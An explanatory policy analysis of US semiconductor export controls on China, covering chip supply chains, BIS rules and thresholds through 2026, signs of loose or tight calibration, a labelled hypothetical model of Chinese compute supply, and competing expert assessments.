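# Were US chip export controls calibrated to how Chinese firms, supply chains and institutions adapt?

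## The controls and the technology they restrict

US export controls on semiconductors bar companies from sending certain computer chips, and the machines and expertise for making them, to China without a government licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them. The early rules targeted individual companies, above all the telecommunications maker Huawei in 2019. Since 7 October 2022 they have covered the whole country. They mainly restrict AI chips, processors that do the huge numbers of simple parallel calculations needed to train and run AI models. Developers need these chips in bulk. In *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Gregory Allen (2025) put the price of a leading chip at $25,000 to $60,000 and the size of the largest cluster in March 2025 at more than 200,000 chips. Allen is a former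 Pentagon AI official now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

Chinese firms, their suppliers and Chinese state bodies respond to such rules by stockpiling, redesigning products, changing suppliers, smuggling, renting computing power abroad and funding domestic replacements. A response that reduces a control's effect is an adaptation. Calibration is how well a control's target, strictness, scope, timing and speed of revision fit the way the restricted side actually responds. Observers disagree about how well calibrated the controls have been. Some hold that they gained valuable time, others that they were too slow and too easy to evade, and others that they sped up the self-reliance Washington wanted to prevent.

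### How an AI chip comes to exist

The work starts at a design company, such as Nvidia or AMD in the United States or Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon in China. A modern chip holds tens of billions of transistors, too many to place by hand, so engineers lay them out with electronic design automation software. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA (formerly Mentor Graphics) lead that market. Siemens is German, but all three suppliers keep most of their staff in the United States, as Allen noted in CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* (2022). CUDA, the software that programmers use to write code for Nvidia's chips, makes it hard for customers to switch to another supplier, because they would have to rebuild much of what CUDA supplies for free. Nvidia had 95 percent of AI chip sales in China in 2022, according to one brokerage estimate that Allen cited.

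Most chip design companies own no factory. They send the finished layout to a foundry, a contract manufacturer that builds circuits on discs of silicon, one layer at a time. For each layer, machines deposit a thin film, coat it with light-sensitive material, project a pattern onto it, etch away the unprotected parts, then clean and inspect the result. The industry calls each generation of this process a "node" and names it after a length in nanometres (nm). A smaller number means denser and more efficient transistors, although it no longer measures any part of the chip. The leading AI chips of 2025 came from the 3 to 5 nm nodes, according to *AI chip supply chain constraints* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power. Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all of them. China's most advanced foundry, SMIC, had been stuck at 7 nm for years when Allen testified in December 2025.

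A processor this fast sits idle unless data reaches it quickly. High-bandwidth memory speeds up the transfer by stacking memory chips, wiring them together through the silicon, and placing the stack beside the processor. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* gives a speed of about 25 gigabytes per second for traditional memory and 3,350 for high-bandwidth memory. Three companies split the market in 2023, with SK Hynix of South Korea at 53 percent, Samsung, also of South Korea, at 38 percent, and Micron of the United States at 9 percent. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that this memory makes up about half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*.

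Packaging joins the logic chip to the memory stacks. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* describes TSMC's method, which places them side by side on a thin slice of silicon that carries signals between them. A shortage of this packaging held back AI hardware worldwide from late 2024 to early 2025, more than a shortage of the chips themselves did.

The United States, Japan and the Netherlands together account for nearly 90 percent of world sales of advanced chipmaking machines, according to CSIS's *Blocking China’s Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are American, Tokyo Electron is Japanese, and ASML, which dominates lithography (projecting circuit patterns onto wafers), is Dutch. Governments can control these machines more easily than chips. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*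 points out that the machines are heavy, hard to install and built in small lots, whereas chips are made by the millions and fit in a pocket. Many of the machines also need spare parts and visits from the maker's engineers for as long as they run, so a supplier's government keeps some leverage after the sale.

### Why EUV matters, and how to do without it

ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, and it has never delivered one to China. The older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The difference is mostly one of wavelength. The finest pattern that a machine can print in a single exposure follows a standard formula:

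half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers, and k is a process factor that cannot fall below 0.25. The best DUV machines use light of 193 nm and have an aperture of 1.35, which gives a minimum half-pitch of about 36 nm. The standard EUV machine uses light of 13.5 nm and has an aperture of 0.33, which gives a minimum of about 10 nm. The tightest wiring in TSMC's 7 nm generation has a half-pitch of roughly 20 nm, which EUV can print in one exposure but DUV cannot.

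Several DUV exposures can print a pattern that is too dense for one. In this technique, called multipatterning, engineers split the pattern into two or more sparser ones and print them in turn, each in the gaps left by the last. Every extra pass needs its own coating, exposure, etching and inspection, so the same factory finishes fewer wafers in a month. Each pass must also line up with the others to within a few nanometres, and each can introduce defects. If every extra pass ruined 2 percent of the chips, to take an illustrative figure, ten extra passes would ruin about 18 percent. The delays and losses grow with each new node because finer patterns need more splitting.

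TSMC made its first 7 nm chips by multipatterning, before it moved to EUV. SMIC used the same method for the processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone, released in August 2023. The lack of EUV therefore makes advanced Chinese chips more expensive and scarcer but does not rule them out. It also makes etching, deposition and inspection machines more important, because multipatterning relies on them heavily. Much of this equipment can be used on a 28 nm production line for car parts as well as a 7 nm line for AI chips. A ban limited to machines that only advanced factories need misses this shared equipment, and extending the ban to cover it would hit the ordinary chip trade.

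### The legal tools

The basic instrument is the licence requirement, under which an exporter needs approval from BIS before shipping. Its strictness depends on the review policy. Under a "presumption of denial" the requirement works as a ban, while under "case-by-case" review an applicant has a real chance of approval. The tools differ in what triggers the requirement. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) sorts them into controls on listed goods, named users, uses and services.

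The October 2022 controls restricted an AI chip only if it reached two limits, a total processing performance of 4,800 and aate of data exchange with other chips of 600 gigabytes per second. Total processing performance measures calculating speed as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers processed. Nvidia's A100, which many AI developers then relied on, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score of 4,992 was above the limit.

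In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange threshold, which designers had found easy to stay below, and added performance density, which is a chip's performance score divided by its area in square millimetres. The A100 measures 826 square millimetres, giving it a density of about 6. The strictest category now covers every chip that scores 4,800 or more, and data-centre chips that score at least 1,600 and have a density of at least 5.92. Without the density test, a company could have replaced one large forbidden chip with several small permitted ones.

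The Entity List is a BIS list of foreign organisations to which nobody may sell controlled goods without a licence, but a listed organisation can evade it by trading under another name. End-use rules require a licence for otherwise unrestricted goods if the exporter knows that they will go into a forbidden activity. In October 2022 BIS applied this requirement to the production of "advanced-node" chips in China, meaning logic chips at 16 nm or below, working memory at 18 nm or below and storage memory with 128 or more layers. A related rule requires US citizens and companies to obtain a licence before they support such production, even when no American goods are involved. Regulators usually use these rules to control machines that can serve both old and new production lines, but the rules depend heavily on what the customer tells the seller.

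These controls would not reach a chip that a Taiwanese factory sells to a Chinese buyer, so BIS also uses the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods that foreign companies make with US technology. Practically every advanced chip factory uses some American machines, which allowed BIS to forbid TSMC in 2020 to make Huawei's chips. In December 2024 BIS extended the rule to chipmaking equipment. A foreign-built machine can now fall under US control if it contains even one chip from a factory with US tools, which in practice means any chip. BIS exempted exports from Japan, the Netherlands and other countries with equivalent controls, but not from South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel. CSIS observes that US officials do not expect Chinese companies inside China to obey the rule. It works on American and allied companies because they have a great deal to lose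 by breaking it.

### Timeline

- 16 May 2019: BIS puts Huawei on the Entity List.
- 2019: The Dutch government, under US pressure, withholds the licence that ASML needs to ship an EUV machine to China. SMIC had ordered one in April 2018.
- May and August 2020: BIS applies the foreign direct product rule to Huawei, which cuts the company off from TSMC.
- 7 October 2022: BIS imposes the first country-wide controls on AI chips, together with controls on chipmaking equipment and American expertise.
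- March 2023: The Dutch and Japanese governments announce their own controls on advanced chipmaking equipment.
- 17 October 2023: BIS rewrites the chip thresholds and extends them to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.
- 2 December 2024: BIS restricts high-bandwidth memory, widens the foreign direct product rule for equipment and adds 140 organisations to the Entity List.
- 13 January 2025: BIS issues the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips that sorts countries into tiers, with most compliance due from 15 May.
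- April 2025: The Trump administration halts sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip built for China to fit under the October 2023 limits, by requiring a licence.
- 13 May 2025: BIS announces that it will rescind the diffusion rule and will not enforce it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records.
- July and August 2025: The administration lets H20 sales resume, then agrees with Nvidia on a 15 percent share of the revenue.
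- December 2025: President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the much stronger H200 to China in return for a payment to the US government.
- 15 January 2026: BIS moves chips of the H200 class from presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
- 19 November 2026: An interim final rule on remote access, chip design and diversion takes effect.

The January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) loosened the controls considerably. It allows case-by-case review of chips with a total processing performance below 21,000, more than four times the October 2022 limit, and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American orders, and a US laboratory must test the chips before export. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker ships to customers in the United States.

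The November rule tightens the controls again by restricting remote access to chips. Until then a Chinese company could legally rent time on chips that it could not buy, because BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power is not an export. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to give companies headquartered in China more than 12 million units of total processing performance, equivalent to about 760 H200s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the other changes, including new licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil and the formal removal of most of the diffusion rule. The rule may still change, since BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. A remote access bill passed by the House is also pending in Congress, and Senate proposals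 would have the Commerce Department track AI chips and would press the Netherlands and Japan to match US equipment controls, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

### What the October 2022 rules were for

BIS justified the 2022 rules by China's military modernisation, weapons programmes and human rights abuses. That explains why the government acted, but it hardly says what the rules should achieve in the chip industry. Allen's account for CSIS, published within days, is much more specific and became the standard reading. He inferred four aims from the structure of the rules:

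1. Cut the Chinese AI industry off from high-end chips.
2. Stop Chinese companies from designing their own, by denying them US design software and the foreign factories that depend on US tools.
3. Stop Chinese factories from making advanced chips, by denying them US equipment.
4. Stop Chinese companies from building that equipment, by denying them US components.

Each aim after the first addresses a likely Chinese response to the previous one. If BIS had only blocked Nvidia's sales, it would have sent Nvidia's customers to Chinese chip designers, which had lacked customers. In this sense, the 2022 controls were designed with adaptation in mind, at least the kind that moves down the supply chain one step at a time.

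According to Allen, the administration intended to hold the chip thresholds constant, so that China's permitted hardware would fall further behind as the rest of the world advanced. The effect on AI was supposed to build up over years, and Allen pointed out in an interview with The Wire China that his title had not been "crushing China immediately in AI". The effect on factories was meant to be more abrupt. Earlier US policy had tried to stay about two generations ahead, whereas the new rules sought to push Chinese chipmaking below the level it had already reached and, in Allen's reading, to put SMIC's 14 nm line and the most advanced plants of the memory maker YMTC out of business. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, described the general goal as keeping "as large of a lead as possible", in a speech that CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* quotes.

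By December 2024 Allen was describing the strategy as having three aims. Two condense the original four. The third, which conflicts with them, is to limit the damage to American companies by letting them keep selling less advanced products in China. Selling a slightly weaker Nvidia chip there undermines the policy if the aim is to deny Chinese AI developers computing power, but serves it if the aim includes protecting Nvidia's revenue. The January 2026 rule moved further toward the third aim. Its cap at half of US shipments suits a government that wants to stay ahead of China by some margin much better than one that wants to deny China the technology.

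## How to tell good calibration from bad

Observers can disagree about whether the same Chinese chip shows that a rule failed, partly because the controls have had several aims and partly because effectiveness is confused with calibration. A control is effective if it leaves China with less than it would otherwise have had, whereas calibration is only about how well the control suited the response that followed. A control can therefore succeed by luck or fail even though officials foresaw the response.

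The October 2022 rules may owe something to luck. They came out eight weeks before ChatGPT, whose success made AI chips far more valuable and a ban on them more painful. In *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* (Welch and Schneider, 2024), a conversation with Gregory Allen and Dylan Patel, Jordan Schneider, who runs the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, calls the rules prescient. Telling foresight from luck requires evidence of what officials expected in 2022, not just of how the rules turned out.

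A rule can anticipate how a firm will adapt and still fail because of weak enforcement, as happened with Huawei's Ascend AI chips. The United States had barred TSMC from making Huawei's chips since 2020, so officials had clearly foreseen that Huawei would try to keep ordering from Taiwan. TSMC still made Ascend parts in 2023 and 2024. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, puts the number at nearly three million dies, the bare pieces of silicon that go into a finished chip.

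Those dies also show how easily an observer can mistake diversion for localisation. The Washington technology policy think tank ITIF (2025) cites Huawei's move from TSMC to factories in mainland China as evidence that the controls sped up Chinese progress. McGuire suspects that TSMC also made most, perhaps all, of the later Ascend chips. If so, the apparent localisation was largely diversion. The remedy for diversion is better enforcement, while localisation might be a reason to narrow the ban.

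### Design-out and design-around

A Chinese company that wants to stop depending on a restricted US product can replace it or make it unnecessary. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, by Whitney, Schleich and Reinsch, calls the first response design-out and the second design-around. The report opens a four-part CSIS series that stresses the cost of controls to American suppliers. Two such suppliers, Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, funded it.

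Design-out means switching to an equivalent product from another source. A foundry does this when it buys an etching machine from NAURA, China's largest equipment maker, instead of Applied Materials. The CSIS report on chipmaking equipment, reposted by The Republic of Agora (2024), distinguishes Chinese replacements from those made in third countries. Washington spent so long negotiating with Japan and the Netherlands because of third-country replacements. If an American ban only moves an order from California to Tokyo, the American company loses a sale and the Chinese factory still gets its machine.

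Design-around means developing a different technique that doesn't require the restricted product. The series uses packaging as its main example. A designer who cannot get one very advanced chip can combine several less advanced ones, called chiplets, in a single package and recover much of the performance. In CSIS's *Designing Out U.S. Technology*, William Reinsch cites the Jasminer X4, a Chinese cryptocurrency-mining chip that stacks logic directly on memory to raise speed and save energy.

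Regulators can foresee design-out fairly well, because the substitute does the same job as the original. They can ask who makes the next-best version, how far behind it is, and which imported parts its maker needs. The October 2022 ban on American components for Chinese toolmakers follows this reasoning. Design-around is harder to plan for because it changes which product is scarce. Once buyers can combine weaker chips, a tighter limit on individual chips achieves less, and officials have to notice that they now need to control packaging, which joins them.

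### Signs that a control is too loose

A threshold is in the wrong place if a company can meet it by slightly altering a product and its customers lose little. After October 2022, Nvidia sold Chinese customers modified chips that stayed under the new limits. BIS later judged that they offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to a CSIS report reposted by The Republic of Agora (2025). The 2022 rule on working memory covered the 17 nm process of the Chinese memory maker CXMT, so the company just relabelled it 18.5 nm, according to Patel. BIS responded in December 2024 by adding physical criteria, including the size of the memory cell, that a new label cannot change.

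The test of a threshold's calibration is how much useful capability remains legal below it. The existence of legal products just below the threshold proves little, because every threshold leaves some.

How quickly officials update a control matters as much as how strict it is. Allen observed in the ChinaTalk conversation that Chinese customers and their suppliers look for loopholes continuously, while the US government manages one update a year. If companies found a workaround three months after each update and officials took another nine months to close it, the control would work as intended for a quarter of the time, however strict its rules were.

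Advance warning gives buyers a chance to stockpile. The December 2024 restriction on high-bandwidth memory took effect a month after publication, and Schneider predicted planes full of memory chips flying to China over the holidays. Patel saw a reason for the delay, since Samsung made much of this memory for Chinese buyers and Nvidia no longer wanted the older type, so suppliers could not easily sell their stock elsewhere. Chinese factories got a much earlier warning from the long negotiations with allies, and used it to buy machines years before they could install them.

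Smuggling is harder to interpret. A high mark-up on smuggled chips shows that a control has made them scarce, but a large volume shows that many chips are getting past it. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, is therefore only partly right that a black market proves the controls are working. It describes smuggling in small, irregular batches that cannot support the training of large models. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China, which is hard to reconcile with small batches.

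### Signs that it is too tight

A control is too tight if American companies lose sales while Chinese users can easily replace the products. Showing this requires evidence of both the lost sales and the substitutes. In August 2026 the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies trading with China, published a survey of its members on export licensing. Many reported long delays, and 82 percent of those companies said that a Chinese or other non-American supplier could already provide the delayed product (Khalid 2026, *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing*). The companies have a reason to say this, because they want faster licences, and the alternative products may be inferior. Still, if most of the delayed goods have good substitutes, the delays mainly hurt the exporters.

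Some analysts predicted this outcome. ChinaFile's *New Export Controls on Chinese Semiconductors May Prove Self-Defeating* (2022), published three weeks before the country-wide rules, warned that limits on older equipment would hurt American firms without doing much to hold back Chinese innovation. The damage to American toolmakers was slow to appear. SemiAnalysis counted the first 24 months under the controls among the best in the toolmakers' history, according to *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, by the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE). But Chinese stockpiling produced some of those sales, so they don't show that the rules were well calibrated. Record revenue can be a sign that a control is loose, with losses coming once Chinese buyers have stocked up. Reinsch expects the losses to grow, and worries that American companies will then spend less on the research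 that keeps them ahead.

The scope of export controls can also outgrow the regulator's capacity to enforce them. The Biden administration described its policy as a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict protection for a few technologies. Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, argues that the controls have since spread across large parts of the chip industry. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc grew in a similar way, which weakened enforcement and encouraged allies to defect. Controlling too many goods can therefore make controls less effective, because the same inspectors have more to watch and allies have more reason to ignore violations.

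### Signs that point either way

Officials have to revise controls to keep up with adaptation, so frequent change is not a fault in itself, but the reason for each change matters. According to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, governments used to adjust controls only when an adversary changed its behaviour, a new threat emerged or technology reduced the risk, and did not use them as bargaining chips. The halt and resumption of Nvidia's H20 sales within a few months of 2025 do not fit that pattern. Reversals like this can combine the drawbacks of a ban with those of open trade. Chinese developers get some of the chips but still have reason to invest in domestic ones, since the next halt could be months away.

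A threshold that moves with Chinese capability also gives American companies a reason to exaggerate how good Chinese chips are, as McGuire describes in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. If the rule permits sales of anything slightly better than China's best chip, exaggeration can win a company a market it wouldn't gain under a fixed threshold. Officials then have to calibrate the rule using information from companies that profit from distorting that information.

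All these signs are harder to interpret because BIS published no measure of success for the October 2022 rules. It set no numerical target, such as an intended lead in years, a ratio of computing power or a ceiling on Chinese chip output. Without a clear measure, each side can choose the one that favours it. ICLE recommends clear metrics and regular reassessment, whichever policy a government prefers.

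A good measure would also have to track the US advantage in AI, not just in hardware. Chatham House (2026) argues that US policy is too focused on hardware and that AI technology has outgrown this approach. If Chinese developers can get much better models from the same chips, the US could hold the hardware gap steady and still lose the AI advantage the gap was meant to protect.

Reinsch has come to doubt that any version of the controls works. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* argues that over-controlling, under-controlling and technical fixes all fail, which leaves the United States to "run faster". This is a fair warning against expecting a perfect rule, but some rules still let through far more than others for the same loss of sales.

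### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that without controls China would import 100 units of computing power in year 0, growing by 30 percent a year, and make 10 units itself, growing by 40 percent. Controls end the imports. Chinese buyers then have to buy domestic chips, and Chinese output grows by 100 percent a year. The supply in year t is:

without controls: 100 × 1.3^t + 10 × 1.4^t

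with controls: 10 × 2^t

The last column of the table shows the result if Chinese output under controls grows by only 70 percent a year.

| Year | No controls | Controls, 100% growth | Controls, 70% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 247 | 80 | 49 |
| 5 | 425 | 320 | 142 |
| 6 | 558 | 640 | 241 |
| 9 | 1,267 | 5,120 | 1,186 |
| 10 | 1,668 | 10,240 | 2,016 |

At 100 percent growth, the controls cut China's supply by about two-thirds in year 3, but by year 6 China gets more computing power each year than it would have without them. At 70 percent growth this happens in year 10, and at 50 percent in year 19. A modest error in the assumed growth rate can therefore move the date by about a decade.

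Annual supply also overstates how quickly China recovers, because chips bought in earlier years keep working. By the end of year 5, China has received a total of 630 units under the 100 percent path, compared with 1,439 without controls, and the total doesn't catch up until year 8.

The crossover depends on the controls themselves making Chinese output grow faster, which the two sides dispute. If output would have doubled every year anyway, the controls only take away imports, and the controlled path never catches up. FDD takes roughly this view, pointing out that Beijing set up its national chip fund in 2014 and wrote self-sufficiency into its industrial plans in 2015, years before the controls. CSIS researchers add, in an analogy reported in Export Compliance Daily's *Researcher Export Controls Should Make China Tech Goals as Expensive and Complicated* (2024), that if the United States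 sold China nuclear submarines, China would take them and copy them as fast as it could.

Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, replies that this confuses what the state wanted with what chipmakers wanted. Beijing wanted Chinese tools, but chipmakers that had to compete at the leading edge did not want to rely on inferior machines. In *Innovation under Pressure* (American Affairs, 2026), Triolo argues that the controls overcame that reluctance. The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. A long-standing policy can explain the funding, and the controls can still explain why toolmakers finally got demanding customers. In the example, the growth rate without controls would then fall somewhere between zero and the rate reached under them.

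A ban on finished chips gives Chinese chipmakers captive customers, while a ban on chipmaking equipment limits how fast they can expand to serve them. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, would therefore strengthen the equipment controls and drop the ban on finished chips, as ICLE notes. In the example, this would leave the 100 units of imports in place and limit the growth of the 10. The drawback is that Chinese AI developers would have all the computing power they could pay for in the meantime.

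### Why the verdict depends on when powerful AI arrives

Whether someone judges the example by year 3 or year 10 depends on when they expect the decisive years to come. ICLE makes this the central question of its brief. If AI that transforms the economy and the military arrives within two or three years, the controls reduce China's computing power when it matters most. If it takes ten years or more, they may mainly cost American firms revenue while China builds its own industry. Patel likewise argues that the restrictions will lead China to win in the long run unless AI has a large effect soon.

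Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued for strong controls in January 2025, expecting extremely capable AI by 2026 or 2027. The researcher Nathan Lambert, allowing for AI executives' optimism, guessed 2030 or a little later. If year 0 of the example is 2022, the crossover comes in 2032 in the slower version, after both dates. In the faster version it comes in 2028, after Amodei's date but before Lambert's. Computing power would matter on either date even if Chinese developers had copied the best models, because running a model for millions of users, or across an army, takes many chips.

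By December 2026 the dispute had narrowed to AI systems that build their own successors. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* asks whether whoever built such systems first would gain a decisive lead, or the effects would spread gradually. A decisive lead would favour the strictest possible controls now. If the effects were gradual, the controls could not be judged by any single year, and later Chinese growth would matter more.

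Rhodium, a research firm that specialises in China, also estimates how much more AI computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms under two policies. With strict enforcement, including an end to H200 sales, it would have 12 times as much in 2027. With a looser policy that lets Chinese firms rent computing power from American cloud companies, the ratio would peak at 7. If Chinese chip production expands slowly, the ratio in 2030 would be 17 under the strict policy and 5 under the looser one. If it expands quickly, the ratios would be 5 and 3.

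These figures allow a rough test of the self-reliance argument. Suppose that strict controls cause the fast Chinese expansion and that the looser policy would have prevented it. Even on this assumption, which favours the critics, Rhodium's numbers give the United States a larger lead in 2027 under strict controls and the same ratio of 5 in 2030 under either policy. The critics' case would have to rest on the 2030s, when the fast-growing Chinese industry would continue to expand.

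### Three answers

Chris McGuire thinks the controls have delayed China's progress and are still doing so. McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under Biden, when the White House was shaping the controls. McGuire concedes that China has localised many industries, but says Western companies had lost interest in most of them. In AI chips, McGuire argues, China has to catch up with the world's best-funded supply chain without the machines its rivals use. In December 2025, McGuire compared Nvidia's and Huawei's product plans and forecast that Nvidia's best chip would go from about 5 times as powerful as Huawei's to 17 times by late 2027. Even on generous assumptions about Huawei's factories, McGuire expected the computing power they produce to fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 percent in 2027.

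But a falling share is compatible with rapid Chinese growth. In McGuire's generous case, Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Huawei could double its output every year and still fall behind if Nvidia's chips improved fast enough. The forecast therefore supports the claim that the controls have preserved a lead, but it is little evidence of whether they also sped up Chinese production.

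Allen, Schneider and Patel think the controls had the right aim but were slow and full of loopholes. Schneider called the October 2022 rules excellent and gave those of December 2024 no more than a C+. Allen says the rules ran to more than 200 pages and updates came a year apart because so many parties had to agree, including several US agencies, the chip industry and allied governments. Schneider would have used the foreign direct product rule to force the allies to act. If the three are right, Chinese purchases will dip after each new rule and recover through the next loophole, as Patel says they did after October 2022 and October 2023, until Washington acts faster and tolerates more friction. The weakness of this view is that almost any failure can be blamed on the latest loophole, but a prompt, well-enforced rule that still failed to slow China would be evidence against it.

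Triolo believes that the controls sped up the self-reliance they were supposed to prevent, and that the strategy of holding choke points has failed. Triolo predicts that by 2028 every new Chinese chip factory will be able to run with half its tools made in China, even without state support. Both this prediction and McGuire's could come true if those factories are still stuck at 7 nm.

Charles Wessner of CSIS argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (2026) that controls can slow China but cannot secure lasting American leadership. He would combine targeted restrictions with sustained investment in innovation.

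Nvidia has the most money at stake. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues, according to Rhodium, that tighter controls would hasten Chinese self-reliance and waste the chance to keep China dependent on American computing power. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that the United States is best served when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology. If he is right, Chinese companies will keep buying American chips if they can, and will build fewer of their own as a result. FDD expects Beijing to prevent that, and notes that Chinese officials and state media warned against relying on US chips even after Washington allowed H20 sales to resume. The H200 licences available since January 2026 test this directly, because they let Chinese companies choose, as far as Beijing permits, between a much better American chip and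 chips from a domestic industry that needs their orders.

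## What officials expected, and what earlier embargoes had shown

US officials put very little on record about how they expected China to respond to the October 2022 controls. Their speeches, rules and testimony describe Chinese ambitions at length, and some point to weaknesses in the Chinese chip industry, but almost none gives a date for the expected response. Most of what officials believed has to be inferred from what they chose to restrict.

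### From a fixed lag to the largest possible lead

In the early 2000s Washington tried to keep China about two generations behind in processors. The technology China was allowed to buy could therefore advance as fast as America's. If a new generation arrived every two years, Chinese companies could buy in 2004 what American companies had bought in 2000, and in 2006 what they had bought in 2002. Chinese buyers could always expect something better soon, so they had little reason to pay for domestic substitutes. But the lag would last only as long as Chinese companies needed imports to advance.

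Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn argued in 2020 for keeping China dependent on other countries for advanced chips. This strategy also assumes that Chinese companies will keep buying foreign chips as long as those are better than domestic ones, and it works only if someone keeps selling to them.

The first Trump administration put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020 but imposed only a partial ban. BIS would normally refuse a licence only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm or below, as Steinfeld recounts in *Chips, China and Choke Points*, a law journal article on the costs of the controls. The wording implies that officials expected SMIC to be unable to get below 10 nm without such items. Public evidence already contradicted this, because TSMC and Samsung had both made 7 nm chips in volume on older DUV machines, as Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen point out in *Silent Saboteurs*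 (2025). Those machines are also used on less advanced production lines.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, abandoned the idea of a fixed lag in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), a speech he gave three weeks before the country-wide rules. He expected China to fight back, describing a competitor willing to spend "nearly limitless resources" on overtaking the United States, but he did not estimate what those resources would achieve or by when. His goal of the largest possible lead is also hard to test, because no particular lead would count as a failure. Sullivan cited Russia as evidence that controls could do serious damage, saying it now had to put dishwasher chips in its military equipment. But Russia had hardly any chip industry and had been under these sanctions for only about half a year, so its experience was weak evidence of how China would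 respond over several years.

The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2023) described the new policy as a bet that weakening China now was worth more than keeping leverage for later. This assumed that China could not recover by developing equivalent technology itself. CNAS had no doubt that this was true in the short term, because American companies dominated chipmaking tools and AI chip design. It was much less certain about the long term, and it did not say how long the short term would last.

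### What the October 2022 rules assumed

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the text of the October rules, makes numerical forecasts only about paperwork. BIS expected about 1,700 more licence applications a year, 1,600 of them for advanced chips and the computers that contain them. Thea Kendler, who ran the rule-making and licensing side of BIS, told the Senate in May 2023 that BIS and its partner agencies had reviewed 5,064 applications for China in 2022 (*Statement of Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, 2023), so the forecast meant an increase of about a third. That increase was doubtful, because Kendler also said that exporters seldom apply for licences they expect BIS to refuse, and BIS planned to refuse most of the new applications. The agency can check the forecast against its own records, but the forecast concerns American exporters, not Chinese companies.

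Major federal rules usually come with an assessment of costs and benefits, which might have forced BIS to set out how it expected Chinese buyers to respond. BIS did not have to produce one because rules on military and foreign affairs are exempt. Citing urgency, it also skipped the usual public consultation and invited comments only after issuing the rules. Allied governments and many companies already knew about the plan, so BIS had evidently discussed it with them in private, but the public cannot see which assumptions they challenged.

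Some provisions do show what BIS expected. It wrote that Chinese organisations had previously diverted Chinese-designed chips to military use, and it required a licence to send certain advanced Chinese chip technology abroad. It extended existing restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations to more foreign-made goods, because many supercomputer parts that depend on American technology are made outside the United States. It also restricted the parts Chinese companies would need to build their own chipmaking machines. BIS therefore expected Chinese companies to order from foreign factories, look for foreign substitutes and copy American tools, and they later did all three.

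Alan Estevez, who headed BIS, said more about timing three weeks later, in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022). He explained that only American companies made the eleven or so types of machine that BIS had added to its control list. He conceded that ASML and Tokyo Electron could develop their own versions over time, but he expected a deal with their governments first. He had a timetable in mind but declined to give it. Just before the rules came out, a senior official had told reporters that unilateral controls would become less effective over time unless other countries joined, according to the website Prasashan.

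Events have tested Estevez's forecast. He was right that a deal was close, since the Dutch and Japanese governments announced their own controls in March 2023, five months after the American ones. That was soon enough to stop ASML from copying American machines, the kind of future competition he was worried about. But the deal came too late to stop ASML from filling Chinese orders for the machines it already made. *Hard Then, Harder Now* recounts how Chinese companies used the interval to stock up on lithography machines and other equipment that foreign suppliers already sold.

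### "Calibrated and targeted"

Kendler told the Senate that BIS's approach to China was "calibrated and targeted", and compared it to using a scalpel. She meant that it balanced security against ordinary trade. She was also confident that the rules would withstand Chinese countermeasures. China was pouring resources into semiconductors, she said, but it knew that money alone would not be enough. As evidence, she said that SMEE, China's only maker of lithography machines, had made no major advance since its 90 nm equipment, and that SMIC had removed its 14 nm process from the list of services on its website.

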